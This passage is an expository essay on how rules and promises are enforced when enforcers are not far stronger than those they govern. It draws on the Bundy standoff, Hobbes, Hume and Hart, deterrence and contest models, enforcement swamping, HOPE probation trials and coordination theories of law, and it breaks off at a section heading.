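# Enforcement and commitment when enforcers are not far stronger than those they govern

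## What enforcement requires, and what it means to be stronger

Enforcement means detecting breaches of a rule and penalizing those who commit them. In most modern states the police and the courts do this, and they are usually far stronger than the people they act against, such as burglars and drunk drivers. But many rules and promises lack such backing. States sign treaties that no court could force them to keep, governments make peace with rebel armies they failed to defeat, and some researchers expect AI systems that nobody could easily overpower. Political philosophers have long asked whether anyone keeps rules under such conditions, and economists, biologists and AI researchers have taken up the question more recently. The answer depends on what it means for one party to be stronger than another.

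The dispute between the Nevada rancher Cliven Bundy and the federal government is a useful case, because force failed in it. In 1993 Bundy refused to sign a new agreement for grazing his cattle on federal land. A federal court permanently barred him from grazing them there in 1998, and in 2013 Judge Larry Hicks noted that the government could seize and impound the animals if Bundy kept violating the injunction, according to E&E News' *BLM mum as Bundy sends cattle to market*. The Bureau of Land Management, the agency in charge of the land, tried to do so in 2014. Yachnin (2020), in *Bundy victory keeps anti government activism simmering*, described how the family rallied heavily armed supporters, some of them from private militias, who blockaded the roundup until the agents abandoned it. In August 2020 the cattle were still grazing on public land, Yachnin wrote, and officials had not made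 a second attempt. (The criminal case against Bundy failed too, but for a reason that had nothing to do with rifles: as Nevada Appeal's *Appeals court denies bid to resurrect Bundy standoff case* (2020) explains, a judge stopped the trial in 2018 because of misconduct by the prosecutors.)

The order bound Bundy in law as much after the standoff as before it, but the standoff changed what he could expect to happen if he ignored it. An ordinary defendant hands over the cattle because he knows he would lose a fight, so the police hardly need to use force. When a defendant has a serious chance of winning, the court has worse choices: it can wait, bargain, ask for reinforcements or let the matter drop. The federal government had vastly more force than Bundy's supporters, but the roundup still stopped, whether because the agents on the spot thought they would lose or because they thought a herd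 of cattle was not worth the bloodshed. Enforcement therefore depends on the strength that an enforcer can and will bring to the particular contest.

### Enforcers, promises and threats

An enforcer is whoever detects breaches of a rule and imposes the penalty. The governed are those to whom the rule applies, and they may be persons, armed groups, companies, states or AI systems. When the enforcer is not itself a party to the rule or agreement, economists call this third-party enforcement. For example, a bank lends to a shopkeeper, and a court with no stake in the loan can make the shopkeeper repay. A self-enforcing agreement has no outside enforcer, and each party keeps it because doing so is in its own interest. A wholesaler and a shopkeeper who trade every month may deliver and pay on time for years without thinking of the courts, because whoever cheated would lose the other's business.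 Many real agreements rely on both outside enforcement and the parties' own interest, so it is hard to tell from their success alone how much the court contributes.

Commitment means binding oneself so that going back on one's word later would be impossible or leave one worse off. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described promising in these terms in *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). By speaking or writing certain words, people make themselves liable to blame or punishment if they fail to do what they promised. Hart noted that promises matter most when the two sides of an exchange perform at different times, since whoever performs first has to trust the other. This liability is useful only if someone can enforce it.

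When nobody can enforce an agreement, a commitment problem may arise, in which a deal that would benefit all sides fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself to keep it. Suppose a government offers an amnesty to rebels who lay down their weapons. Both sides may prefer peace on those terms to more war. But once the rebels have disarmed, nothing stops the government from arresting them, and if they can foresee this, they will keep fighting.

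A threat, like a promise, is credible if whoever made it would find it worth carrying out when the time came. If several officers would die seizing a man's cattle, he may doubt that the state will ever order the seizure, however many officers it employs.

The question about strength is whether those who would gain by breaking a rule still keep it. This is narrower and more practical than the question of whether a rule without an enforcer counts as law, which none of this settles. Raponi argues in *Is Coercion Necessary for Law* that law and legal obligation do not conceptually require coercion, and adds that international lawyers usually answer sceptics by pointing to the decentralised, less coercive ways in which states enforce international law.

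### The parts of strength

An enforcer has to be able to do more than win a fight. It must notice that somebody has broken the rule and work out who did it with enough confidence to act. It must then seize the violator or their property, or hurt them in some other way, and withstand whatever the violator and their friends do in return.

The first three abilities together determine how likely an enforcer is to punish a breach. That probability is the chance that it notices the breach, times the chance that it then identifies the right culprit, times the chance that it then prevails. Roughly speaking, a would-be violator multiplies this probability by the size of the penalty and weighs the result against the gain from the breach. For example, one hypothetical enforcer notices 95 per cent of breaches, identifies the culprit in 95 per cent of those, and wins only a fifth of the confrontations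 that follow. A second notices 30 per cent of breaches, identifies the culprit in 60 per cent of those, and wins every confrontation. Both punish about 18 per cent of breaches, so they look equally dangerous to the governed. However, extra officers would not help the second enforcer, which already wins every confrontation, and extra investigators would do very little for the first, which loses most of them.

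Retaliation worsens the consequences of catching someone without changing the odds of catching them. A police force may be able to arrest a gang leader but unable to protect the judge who sentences him. An enforcer in that position can win and still decide not to act, so strength, in the narrow sense of being able to win, is a poor guide to whether a threat is credible.

The strength ratio is the enforcer's capacity to prevail in a contest divided by that of the party it acts against. Near parity is a ratio low enough that the governed party has a real chance of defeating or deterring the enforcer. A party that would certainly lose may still deter the enforcer if defeating it would do the enforcer too much harm.

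An enforcer can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another. City police can easily overpower a burglar once they find him, but finding him is hard. Between states the pattern is often the reverse. Payandeh (2010), in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, summarizes Hart's observation in his tenth chapter that violence between states is much more public than violence between individuals. When an army crosses a border, everybody can see it and knows whose it is, but forcing it to withdraw is hard. The offender was also easy to identify in the Nevada grazing dispute, since cattle on open range are difficult to hide and the court already had their owner's name.

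### Stronger than whom?

People who say that the state is stronger than those it governs may be comparing it with one violator, with an organised group of violators, or with all the governed together. These comparisons give very different results. In a hypothetical city with 1,000 police officers and 500,000 other adults, the police outnumber a lone offender by 1,000 to one and an organised band of 200 by five to one, but the other adults together outnumber the police by 500 to one. For simplicity, this example treats each person as equally strong in a fight.

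Police are always weaker than the whole public. Ordinary law enforcement looks easy because police are stronger than each violator individually, an advantage that lasts as long as violators act separately. Bundy could not have resisted the federal agents alone, but he could once he called in his supporters.

Confusing these comparisons leads to two mistakes. The first is to infer from police that a weak enforcer can govern strong parties. A few thousand police govern millions of people who could together overwhelm them, but the police are stronger than each person individually. Their success is not evidence about whether an enforcer can govern a single party stronger than itself, such as a rebel army or a great power. The second mistake is to conclude that nobody can enforce a rule against someone stronger. Many weaker parties may do so by acting together, if they can coordinate.

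Organisation also matters more than numbers, because members of a majority who cannot act together each face their rulers alone. Hart pointed out that rulers can use a legal system to hold down a group larger than their own, depending on the rulers' means of coercion, solidarity and discipline, and on how far the ruled are unable to organise.

### Hobbes, Hume and Hart

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether equal strength makes rules easier or harder to enforce. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that equality leads to conflict. He wrote that people differ in strength by less than it seems, since the weakest can kill the strongest "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". (In the terms used above, the secret killer defeats detection and attribution, and the confederates make the strongest person face a group instead of an individual.) In his account,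 people with roughly equal abilities have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want. When two of them want the same thing, they become enemies, and because neither can be safe from the other, each has reason to strike first.

Hobbes gave his remedy in the seventeenth chapter, which opens the part of the book titled *Of Common-Wealth*. He argued that justice, modesty and mercy run against people's natural passions, and that people keep to them only when they have the will to and can do so safely. They therefore need a visible common power to frighten them into keeping their agreements, because "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words." By a covenant he meant a contract in which at least one side has still to perform, which is where commitment is hardest. He held that the size of the power needed depends on the enemy people fear, so no fixed number of defenders is enough.

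On this account, people who are nearly equal in strength cannot cooperate unless a common power, the sovereign, is much stronger than they are. But if no person is naturally much stronger than the rest, neither is the sovereign, whose strength comes only from subjects who serve as soldiers and constables. Something other than fear of the sovereign must explain why enough of them serve.

In the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among human beings, but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people in dealing with them, and the creatures could hold no property that their masters were bound to respect. He reasoned that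 rules of justice exist because they are useful to those who keep them, and that the strong gain nothing from a rule that protects beings who cannot hurt them. In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier points out that the creatures are in an odd position, since they can obey, give up possessions and resent their low status, but neither take part in nor benefit from the conventions that create rights and duties.

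In Hume's example, the weaker party needs only enough strength to make its resentment felt, even if it could not win, so the relevant part of strength is the capacity to retaliate. Hume also thought that unity matters. He wrote that men acting together have enough bodily force to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women are commonly able to break up the men's confederacy and gain a share in the rights of society. Hume treated the power to hurt others, which Hobbes saw as a reason for war, as a condition for being owed justice at all.

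Hart shared Hobbes's premise that no individual is strong enough to dominate others for long without help, since even the strongest has to sleep, but he drew a more hopeful conclusion from it. Because no one can dominate alone, a system of mutual forbearance is attractive to nearly everyone. Some people will still try to enjoy the system while breaking its rules, and it would be folly for the rest to submit with no organisation to restrain them. But because the advantages of forbearance are so plain, the willing cooperators will normally be more numerous and stronger than any likely combination of wrongdoers. In Hart's scheme, sanctions assure those who would obey anyway that others will not exploit them for it, rather than serving as the usual motive for obedience. The common power then consists of cooperators who have their own reasons to support it, which Hobbes's account lacked.

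Hart then asked what would happen if some people were vastly stronger than others. The wrongdoers might be stronger than the supporters of order, in which case sanctions would fail or do as much damage as the crimes. The weak would submit to the strong in return for protection. Several centres of power would form. They would sometimes fight and sometimes be deterred by the risk of defeat, and they might accept rules on matters they did not care to fight over. Hart thought international relations had looked like this for centuries, with disparities in strength between states making organised sanctions impossible and keeping law away from issues that states regarded as vital.

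In his tenth chapter, Hart adds that states also need sanctions less than individuals do. In Payandeh's summary, individuals who are roughly equal have many chances to injure one another, and natural deterrents alone would not restrain them. States considering war are already deterred a good deal, before any court or council acts, by publicity, the prospect of third states joining in and the unpredictability of the result. Formal sanctions would add little to this deterrence and could not guarantee that powerful states obeyed. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *International Law*, finds much of the chapter obtuse, but counts Hart's thoughts on the absence of organised sanctions among its insights.

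Hart's claim about inequality needs a qualification, because inequality blocks enforcement only against the stronger party. Lesser (2014), in *H.L.A. Hart on International Law*, sets out the familiar complaint that states can enforce international law, if haphazardly, against defeated, weak or unpopular countries, but that even haphazard enforcement may be impossible against strong ones. A much stronger state can police its weaker neighbours very well, but Hume's example suggests that they should worry, because nothing in the arrangement binds the stronger state.

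Payandeh raises a different objection, that Hart compared international law with the wrong part of domestic law. Hart had in mind private and criminal law, where the state has power over the parties, and largely left out constitutional and administrative law, which resemble international law more closely. This matters for enforcement as well as classification, because a court that rules against its own government has no stronger government to enforce the ruling, yet governments often comply. If the comparison holds, agreements and rules without a superior enforcer are common inside well-ordered states, and international relations are less unusual than Hart supposed.

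The three philosophers contradict one another less than they seem to, because they compared the strength of different parties. Hobbes compared individuals with each other, and then each of them with a sovereign. Hume compared a dominant group with a powerless one. Hart compared a coalition of cooperators with the wrongdoers among them, and found the coalition secure as long as no member was far stronger than the others. One can consistently believe that equality among individuals makes a strong coalition possible, that the coalition must be stronger than each violator, and that people it completely overpowers may get no justice from it.

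Hobbes and Hart still disagree on some points. Hobbes expected equals without a common power to break their covenants, whereas Hart thought the risks of war would keep states in an uneasy peace and make them follow some rules. They would also disagree about what happens when powerful weapons spread. Hart wondered whether atomic weapons, once available to all, would make states more equal in power and bring forms of control closer to domestic criminal law. But the opposite could follow just as easily, because a small state with such weapons could deter a large coalition from punishing it. If every state could do that, states would be equal and there would be no enforcement.

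First principles will not settle which of these predictions is right, since each follows from plausible assumptions about incentives, information and what people expect of one another. Only evidence can show how far an enforcer's advantage can shrink before the governed stop complying, and whether compliance then declines gradually or collapses. Evidence is also needed on whether many weak enforcers can hold together against a violator stronger than any of them, given that each would rather leave the fighting to the others. Among parties of similar strength, it must show whether promises last with no one above them to enforce them, and what happens to those promises when one side expects to grow stronger. The question in the case of Hume's creatures is whether those who have nothing to fear from the weak keep any rule in dealing with them, and for how long.

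## Models of deterrence when the punished can fight back

Economists have a standard way of writing down a would-be violator's choice between the gain from a breach and the expected penalty. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person offends if he expects more utility from the offence than from any other use of his time and resources. Let g be the gain from the offence, p the chance that the authorities catch and convict him, and s the sanction, in the same units as the gain. Someone who is neutral about risk cares only about the product of p and s, so he obeys the rule if

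p × s ≥ g

An enforcer facing such a person could halve the chance of conviction, double the sanction, and deter him equally well. Becker pointed out that this saves money, because a lower chance of conviction takes fewer police and judges. He thought the saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so harshly while catching so few offenders.

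All of this takes for granted that a convict will submit to his sentence. Suppose instead that he can resist, that the enforcer then prevails with probability q, and that a violator who wins the confrontation escapes the sanction. He now obeys only if

p × q × s ≥ g

Here p covers noticing the breach and identifying the culprit, and q covers the fight.

### How much stronger the enforcer has to be

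To connect q with strength, economists use a contest success function, a formula that turns the resources each side commits into its chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock supplied the most common one in his work on rent-seeking, in which people spend resources competing for a prize such as a government licence. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argued that the same idea applies to battles, strikes, lawsuits and elections. In Tullock's formula, a side's odds of winning equal the ratio of its resources to its opponent's, raised to a power m. If r is the strength ratio, then

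q = r^m / (1 + r^m)

The exponent m measures how much the outcome depends on relative strength. An enforcer twice as strong as the violator wins two-thirds of the time if m is 1, and eight-ninths of the time if m is 3. As m grows without limit, the formula approaches the Lanchester equations of military combat, in which the stronger force always wins.

Together, the two formulas imply that deterrence requires a strength ratio r for which r^m is at least g / (p × s − g). The table applies this condition to an invented case in which p is 0.5 and s is 10, so a violator who could not resist would expect to lose 5.

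| Gain from violating (g) | Chance of prevailing the enforcer needs (q) | Strength ratio needed if m = 1 | Strength ratio needed if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 0.90 | 9 | 3 |
| 4.9 | 0.98 | 49 | 7 |

An enforcer needs to be much stronger than the violator only when the expected sanction is barely larger than the gain from violation. If the expected sanction is twice the gain, an enforcer of equal strength is enough, and if it is more than twice the gain, a weaker one can be enough. If the gain exceeds 5, no amount of strength will deter the violation. Better detection or a larger sanction can partly substitute for strength. For a gain of 4.5, raising the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts the necessary strength ratio from 9 to 1.5 when m is 1. However, these substitutes become inadequate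 when the enforcer is very weak. Against a violator ten times as strong as the enforcer, the sanction would have to be 66 to deter a gain of 3, and scenarios about superintelligent AI involve much larger gaps in strength.

In the model, whether compliance fades or collapses as an enforcer loses its lead also depends on m. Suppose that people differ in what they would gain from a violation, and that the enforcer goes from being 25 per cent stronger than each of them to 20 per cent weaker. If m is 1, the largest gain the enforcer can deter falls from about 2.8 to 2.2, and most people who used to comply still do. If m is 10, it falls from about 4.5 to 0.5, and hardly any of them do.

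Data on m are scarce. Hirshleifer cited T.N. Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which extra strength made the most difference when the two sides were close to equal. The effect peaked slightly away from equality, which Dupuy attributed to the German army fighting better, unit for unit. These results suggest a fairly sharp contest between armies, but a police raid on a farm or a regulator's dispute with a company could be quite different.

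### Surrender and resistance

Hirshleifer mainly wanted to criticise Tullock's formula. Under it, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent who commits anything. If neither side armed, either could raise its share of the prize from half to the whole with the slightest effort, so peace is never stable. One-sided submission is never stable either, which is awkward in a model of law enforcement because most people submit when the police try to arrest them.

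Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × difference))

where the difference is the enforcer's resources minus the violator's, and k plays the part that m plays in Tullock's formula. He expected the ratio formula to suit clashes on an open battlefield with full information, and the difference formula to suit conflicts in which the loser has places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. The choice matters a good deal near parity. If an enforcer with 20 units of force faces a violator with 10, and both then add 90 units, the difference formula leaves the enforcer's chances where they were. The ratio formula with m at 1 cuts them from 67 per cent to 52 per cent.

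Under the difference formula, one side may submit when the other values the prize much more. In one of Hirshleifer's numerical examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first commits about 66 units of effort and takes 93 per cent of the prize. The second commits none, because it does better by keeping 7 per cent without effort than it could by fighting. When the two sides value the prize more equally, this outcome is no longer stable, and at least one of them has to vary its effort unpredictably. The result therefore depends on what each side has at stake as well as on its strength. A rancher who may lose his herd has reason to commit more to a standoff than an agency with hundreds of other cases.

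Surrender enters the deterrence inequality if the violator loses an amount h by fighting, whoever wins. Once caught, he resists only if he expects to save more than h, so (1 − q) × s must exceed h. When q is 0.9 and the sanction is 10, resistance saves him 1 on average, so he surrenders if he would lose 2 by fighting. The enforcer then imposes the full sanction without a fight. For the gain of 4.5 in the table, a fighting loss of 2 reduces the necessary strength ratio from 9 to about 2.3 when m is 1. The ratios in the table are therefore too high wherever resistance is dangerous or expensive for the violator.

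When violators can resist, it is also harder to substitute severe punishment for certain punishment. A harsher sanction gives a cornered violator more reason to fight, whereas a higher chance of detection does not. Suppose the enforcer would win 60 per cent of fights, and the violator considers fighting as bad as a sanction of 5. If the sanction is 10, resisting would spare him 4 on average, which is less than 5, so he surrenders. Raising the sanction to 15 would increase that saving to 6, so he would fight. Becker's money-saving combination of rare convictions and severe punishments therefore works poorly against people who can defend themselves.

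### Whether the enforcer will act

A violator also has to believe that the enforcer will come. Let b be what the enforcer gains from a successful punishment and c what the attempt costs it, including any retaliation. Acting is worthwhile if

q × b ≥ c

If b is 8 and c is 6, the enforcer needs a q of 0.75 to break even on punishing, which takes a strength ratio of 3 when m is 1. In the earlier illustration, a ratio of 1.5 was enough to deter someone who would gain 3. An enforcer with a ratio of 2 could therefore deter people with that gain if they expected punishment, but they can see that the enforcer would lose by attempting it, so they violate. If the gain is 4.5, an enforcer with a ratio of 5 would benefit from punishing but still would not deter the violation.

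The governed can exploit this by building up defences, which reduces q, or by threatening to hurt the enforcer afterwards, which raises c. In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, Nakao (2019) analysed a similar choice for a country that wants to deter an invasion. It can spend on denial, which makes an attack more likely to fail, or on punishment, which would harm the aggressor's civilians in return. In the model, a clearly inferior country relies on punishment alone, and Nakao's example is North Korea since the Cold War. The enforcer's inequality shows why punishment could appeal to a weak violator too. If retaliation raises c from 6 to 7.2, the strength ratio the enforcer needs rises from 3 to 9. The violator would otherwise have to triple its own strength to get the same protection. If c exceeds b, the enforcer will not act however strong it is.

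An enforcer that deals with many people may punish someone even when that case alone is not worth the trouble, because the others are watching. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Department of Justice on crime control, considered the credibility of sanctions the central problem of law enforcement. An agency that always carries out its threats can change behaviour with few punishments, whereas one known for bluffing has to punish many people before anyone believes it, and it also damages the credibility of other agencies. A concern for reputation increases b in the inequality.

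However, reputation can also discourage an enforcer near parity from punishing, because it might lose the fight in public. Suppose it loses 4 in credibility if defeated, in addition to the 6 it loses by fighting, whether or not it wins. Fighting is then worthwhile only if it wins at least five times out of six, which takes a strength ratio of 5 instead of 3. Such an enforcer may prefer to ignore a violation and claim to be busy elsewhere.

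### Enforcement swamping

Even an enforcer that would win any single confrontation can handle only a limited number at once. Kleiman used the term "enforcement swamping" for cases where violations outgrow the capacity to punish them. Suppose that 100 people would each gain 3 by breaking a rule, that the sanction is 10, and that the enforcer can punish at most 20 of them. If more than 20 break the rule, they share the risk, and each can expect to lose 200 divided by the number of violators. This expected loss is slightly more than the gain of 3 with 66 violators and slightly less with 67.

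Two outcomes are therefore stable. If everybody complies, a lone violator would certainly lose 10 to gain 3, so nobody starts. If everybody violates, each person expects to lose 2 and gain 3, so nobody stops. The people, the penalties and the enforcer are the same in both outcomes, so one cannot infer an enforcer's strength from the rate of compliance.

Resistance makes full compliance more fragile. If the enforcer wins only half of its confrontations, violators gain once there are 34 of them. If it wins 30 per cent, the threshold falls to 21, and below 30 per cent even a lone violator gains. Full compliance remains stable down to that point and looks the same from outside, but fewer people would have to defect together to end it. The calculation favours the enforcer, because it assumes that a contested punishment takes no more officers than an uncontested one.

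Other models have produced similar results. The economist Raaj Sah modelled people who judge their chance of punishment by what happens to those around them, so a lot of crime in one period makes crime look safer in the next. *Modeling the Underlying Dynamics of the Spread of Crime* treats crime as something that spreads through a population, and every version of its model has a low-crime and a high-crime equilibrium with a tipping point between them. The number of active criminals in these models responds more to the rate at which people give up crime than to the rate at which the state imprisons them. The models are abstract, though, and their builders claimed no empirical findings.

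An overwhelmed enforcer can regain control by temporarily adding staff, as Kleiman showed with the example of a car park. Each of 1,000 commuters can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket in spaces meant for shoppers, and the only warden can write 100 tickets a day. If everybody parks illegally, the expected fine is $3, so everybody keeps doing it. With four wardens, the expected fine would be $12. Some commuters would start to pay for parking, which would raise the risk for the rest, and eventually three of the wardens could work elsewhere.

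If there is no money for more wardens, the one warden can start every day at the front of the car park. The 100 drivers nearest the entrance are then certain to get a ticket, so they learn to park legally. As their spaces empty, the warden gets further back each day, until the whole car park is under control. A sign helps, because drivers who know about the policy need fewer tickets before they comply. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) reports that he and Beau Kilmer proved several results of this kind from fairly weak assumptions about behaviour. Extra capacity can reduce the total amount of punishment as well as the number of violations, and a temporary increase can have a lasting effect if it tips the system from one equilibrium to the other.

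Taking targets in turn has a further advantage when they can resist, because the enforcer can use its whole force against each one. But the early stages are also the most dangerous, because the enforcer has to punish the most people then, and each punishment may involve a fight. The method also depends on the targets not acting together. Kleiman acknowledged that if all 1,000 commuters agreed to park illegally on the same day, they could overwhelm the warden again. He thought this unlikely unless they held a meeting or formed a conspiracy, but rebel commanders, trade associations and governments meet regularly. The method doesn't help against a single party stronger than the enforcer.

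### Swift and certain sanctions on probation

Becker's inequality has no term for how soon a punishment arrives, but criminologists usually include speed in their accounts of deterrence. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement research*, a review, says classic deterrence theory has three elements, which are the likelihood of capture, the severity of the sanction and the speed with which it follows. Kleiman thought speed mattered because many offenders are impulsive and care little about the distant future. In his view, American courts were handing out severe sentences almost at random and long after the offence, which is about the worst way to influence such people.

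Judge Steven Alm put the alternative into practice in Honolulu in 2004, when he started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE). Before then, probationers could often fail drug tests or miss appointments many times before a court sent them to prison. Alm warned them in person that every violation would now mean jail at once, though usually for only a few days. In 2009, Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported a randomised trial with 493 probationers. Within a year, police had arrested 21 per cent of the HOPE group for new crimes, against 47 per cent of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group tested positive on 13 per cent of drug tests, against 46 per cent for the other group.

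A later trial elsewhere did not reproduce these results. In 2016 Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported on more than 1,500 probationers at four sites, in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. HOPE-style supervision did not significantly reduce arrests, except for drug-related arrests at one site. The evaluators judged that the sites had implemented the programme well, so poor execution is unlikely to explain the difference. Perhaps Alm had unusual authority over his probationers, or ordinary probation in Honolulu was unusually lax, but neither trial could separate these explanations. Together, the trials suggest that swift and certain sanctions can work very well in some places, but that nobody can yet predict which ones.

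The trials also tested only part of the model. Every probationer faced a court that could jail him at will, so q was close to 1 throughout. The results concern how people respond to the certainty and speed of a punishment they cannot resist.

### Anarchy as a stable system

People may still settle into some kind of order when no enforcer is strong enough to act. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Each participant divides their effort between using what they hold and fighting to keep it or get more. Hirshleifer's book chapter of the same title (Cambridge University Press, published online 2009) gives examples that include international struggles over resources, gang warfare in Chicago under Prohibition, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male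 elephant seals fighting over harems.

Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum they need to survive. Otherwise it breaks down, either into a formless state he called "amorphy" or into something more organised, such as a hierarchy. The first condition concerns how decisive fighting is, which m measures in Tullock's formula. If m is 0.5, a participant with four times the resources of a rival wins only two-thirds of what they fight over, and the rival survives to fight again. If m is 3, a participant with twice the resources wins eight-ninths, can put the winnings into the next fight, and may soon have no rivals left.

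Low decisiveness (m) helps equals live without a ruler, but it also makes them harder to rule. With m at 0.5, an enforcer would have to be 81 times as strong as a violator to win nine confrontations in ten. With m at 10, a lead of 25 per cent would be enough, but a population of equals would probably not stay equal for long. If this is right, people are most likely to manage without enforcement where it is hardest. However, Hirshleifer's anarchy is stable in the sense that it persists, and its members may still spend much of their effort on fighting.

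### What the two sides have to know

Becker denied that his approach assumed perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. He argued that offenders differ from other people in their benefits and costs, and his model also allowed for a person's willingness to do something illegal. Kleiman assumed even less, only that people are on average somewhat less likely to offend when punishment becomes more likely or more severe. But he noted that offenders respond to the risk they perceive, which may lag well behind the actual risk. Deterrence therefore requires both that crime leave offenders worse off and that they expect it to.

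People have more to estimate in a contest than this. To work out q, a violator has to estimate the enforcer's strength, his own, and how decisive a fight would be. To predict whether the enforcer will act, he also has to guess at b and c. An experimenter can tell participants how much damage each unit of punishment will do, but outside the laboratory people often find out by fighting.

Such mistakes matter most near parity, because an enforcer with a large lead can deter even people who badly misjudge it. The violator in the earlier example would gain 3, with p at 0.5, s at 10 and m at 1. If the enforcer is twice as strong as he is, the expected sanction is 3.3 and he ought to obey. But if he underestimates the ratio by 40 per cent and takes it to be 1.2, he expects to lose only 2.7, so he violates the rule and resists when the enforcer comes. If the enforcer is 20 times as strong and he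 again underestimates the ratio by 40 per cent, he expects to lose 4.6 instead of 4.8, and he still obeys.

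## Models in which law works because many people enforce it together

The deterrence models treat the enforcer as a single body with a given strength, but it consists of officers, judges, soldiers and clerks who could each refuse to act. The public greatly outnumbers them, yet they can govern as long as each expects the others to do their part. A soldier who disobeys alone goes to prison, but nobody is left to imprison soldiers if the whole army disobeys. An enforcer's strength therefore depends partly on these expectations, and it can collapse in a day even if the enforcer still has all its weapons.

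The forum post *Do people know Kaushik Basu's theory of law as focal point?* reproduces a comment in which the economist Herbert Gintis traced these expectations for a speed limit of 65 miles an hour. A motorist slows down because a police officer might fine him. The officer writes the ticket because her captain would otherwise punish her, and the captain has a superior too. Nobody in the chain would gain by changing their behaviour alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and many situations have more than one.

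### Law as a choice among equilibria

Becker's model assumes that officials will impose the sanction. Basu, in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), modelled politicians, judges and bureaucrats as self-interested too, so the law has no force of its own. In his account, it works by creating a focal point, an outcome that people converge on because each expects the others to.

Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, put the argument in its most general form by imagining a "Game of Life" that includes everyone and every action anyone could physically take. Passing a law does not change which actions are possible in this game. A judge can order a man to prison whether or not a statute forbids what he did, and the jailers can obey or refuse. So if people care only about physical outcomes, a law cannot create a new equilibrium. For example, if a tax of 12.27 per cent is an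 equilibrium after parliament passes it, it was also one before, since officials could have behaved as if the law existed. Passing the law matters because everybody then knows which equilibrium to expect.

People's behavior can therefore differ from the written law. Connecticut banned contraceptives for many years while shops sold them openly. During the Second World War, American officials and courts let the government imprison Japanese Americans and take their property, despite a constitutional guarantee of due process.

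A law will fail if no equilibrium supports it. In one of the examples in *Laws and Authority*, speeding saves a driver 1 in inconvenience and costs 2x in expected fines, where x is the share of drivers who keep to the limit. The expected fine rises with x because police catch a speeder more easily when few others speed. Drivers therefore comply only if they expect more than half of the others to comply. Suppose that two-thirds of drivers are reckless and would gain 3 by speeding. They always speed, because the expected fine never exceeds 2. At most a third of drivers could then comply, which keeps the expected fine at or below 2/3, so the prudent drivers speed too. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014) similarly argues that laws in conflict with social norms are often ineffective.

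A court that knows how many drivers are reckless can help the prudent ones by ordering safe driving only when enough people would comply. But if the court cares a great deal about safety, it will be tempted to give the order every time. Drivers then learn nothing about each other from the order, and with the numbers in the example, the prudent ones go back to speeding. Mailath and colleagues think real courts face a similar problem. The Supreme Court might have lost authority if it had declared the wartime internment unconstitutional and the government had ignored the ruling.

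The argument explicitly leaves out guilt and fear of God, which might make people obey a law for its own sake. It also has a limit that matters when enforcers are not far stronger than those they govern. Coordination can direct no more than everyone's existing combined force at one person, so in the Game of Life a person with "sufficient strength, weapons or allies" stays out of prison.

### A ruler and two groups of citizens

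The public is stronger than its ruler only if it acts together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modelled the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A ruler decides whether to violate the rights of two groups, and each group then decides whether to resist. The ruler can stay in power with the support of one group, so resistance succeeds only if both groups take part.

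The invented payoffs below have this structure. Each group starts with 10 and loses 1 if it resists. If both groups resist, the ruler falls and they recover what he took.

| What the groups do | Ruler takes 4 from each group | Ruler takes 4 from A and gives 1 of it to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both submit | A 6, B 6 | A 6, B 11 |
| Only A resists | A 5, B 6 | A 5, B 11 |
| Only B resists | A 6, B 5 | A 6, B 10 |
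| Both resist | A 9, B 9 | A 9, B 9 |

A ruler who robs both groups risks joint resistance, because each group prefers to resist if it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the other will. Both may still submit if each doubts that the other will resist. Robbing only A is much safer. B does better by submitting, whatever A does, and A, knowing this, submits too. The ruler keeps 3 and faces no resistance, although the groups together could remove him.

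B may still help A if the game repeats. Helping leaves B with 9 this year instead of 11. Suppose that if B refused, the ruler would rob B as well in every later year, and A would not help. Then B should help A as long as it values next year at least a third as much as this one. But if B expects the ruler to keep sharing his gains, it should stay loyal to him. Both patterns are stable, so the ruler has good reason to convince B that its privileges are safe.

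The groups may also disagree about what counts as a violation. If A sees a new tax as theft and B sees it as ordinary government, B will not think it is abandoning A by failing to resist. A constitution or bill of rights can settle the question in advance. If both groups agree that the ruler may not tax without consent, and each knows that the other will treat any unapproved tax as a reason to resist, the ruler can expect to lose office by imposing one. He then obeys the limit out of self-interest, which Weingast considers necessary for a stable democracy. Hart's willing cooperators need this kind of agreement before they can use their superior numbers.

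A publicly known legal limit can also help officials refuse together to carry out an abuse. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue that when human rights laws are common knowledge, they shape what administrators expect of one another if a government orders them to violate rights. An official who would lose her job by refusing alone may refuse if she expects her colleagues to do the same. On this account, campaigners can restrain a government just by publicising the law.

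### Boycotts and the law merchant

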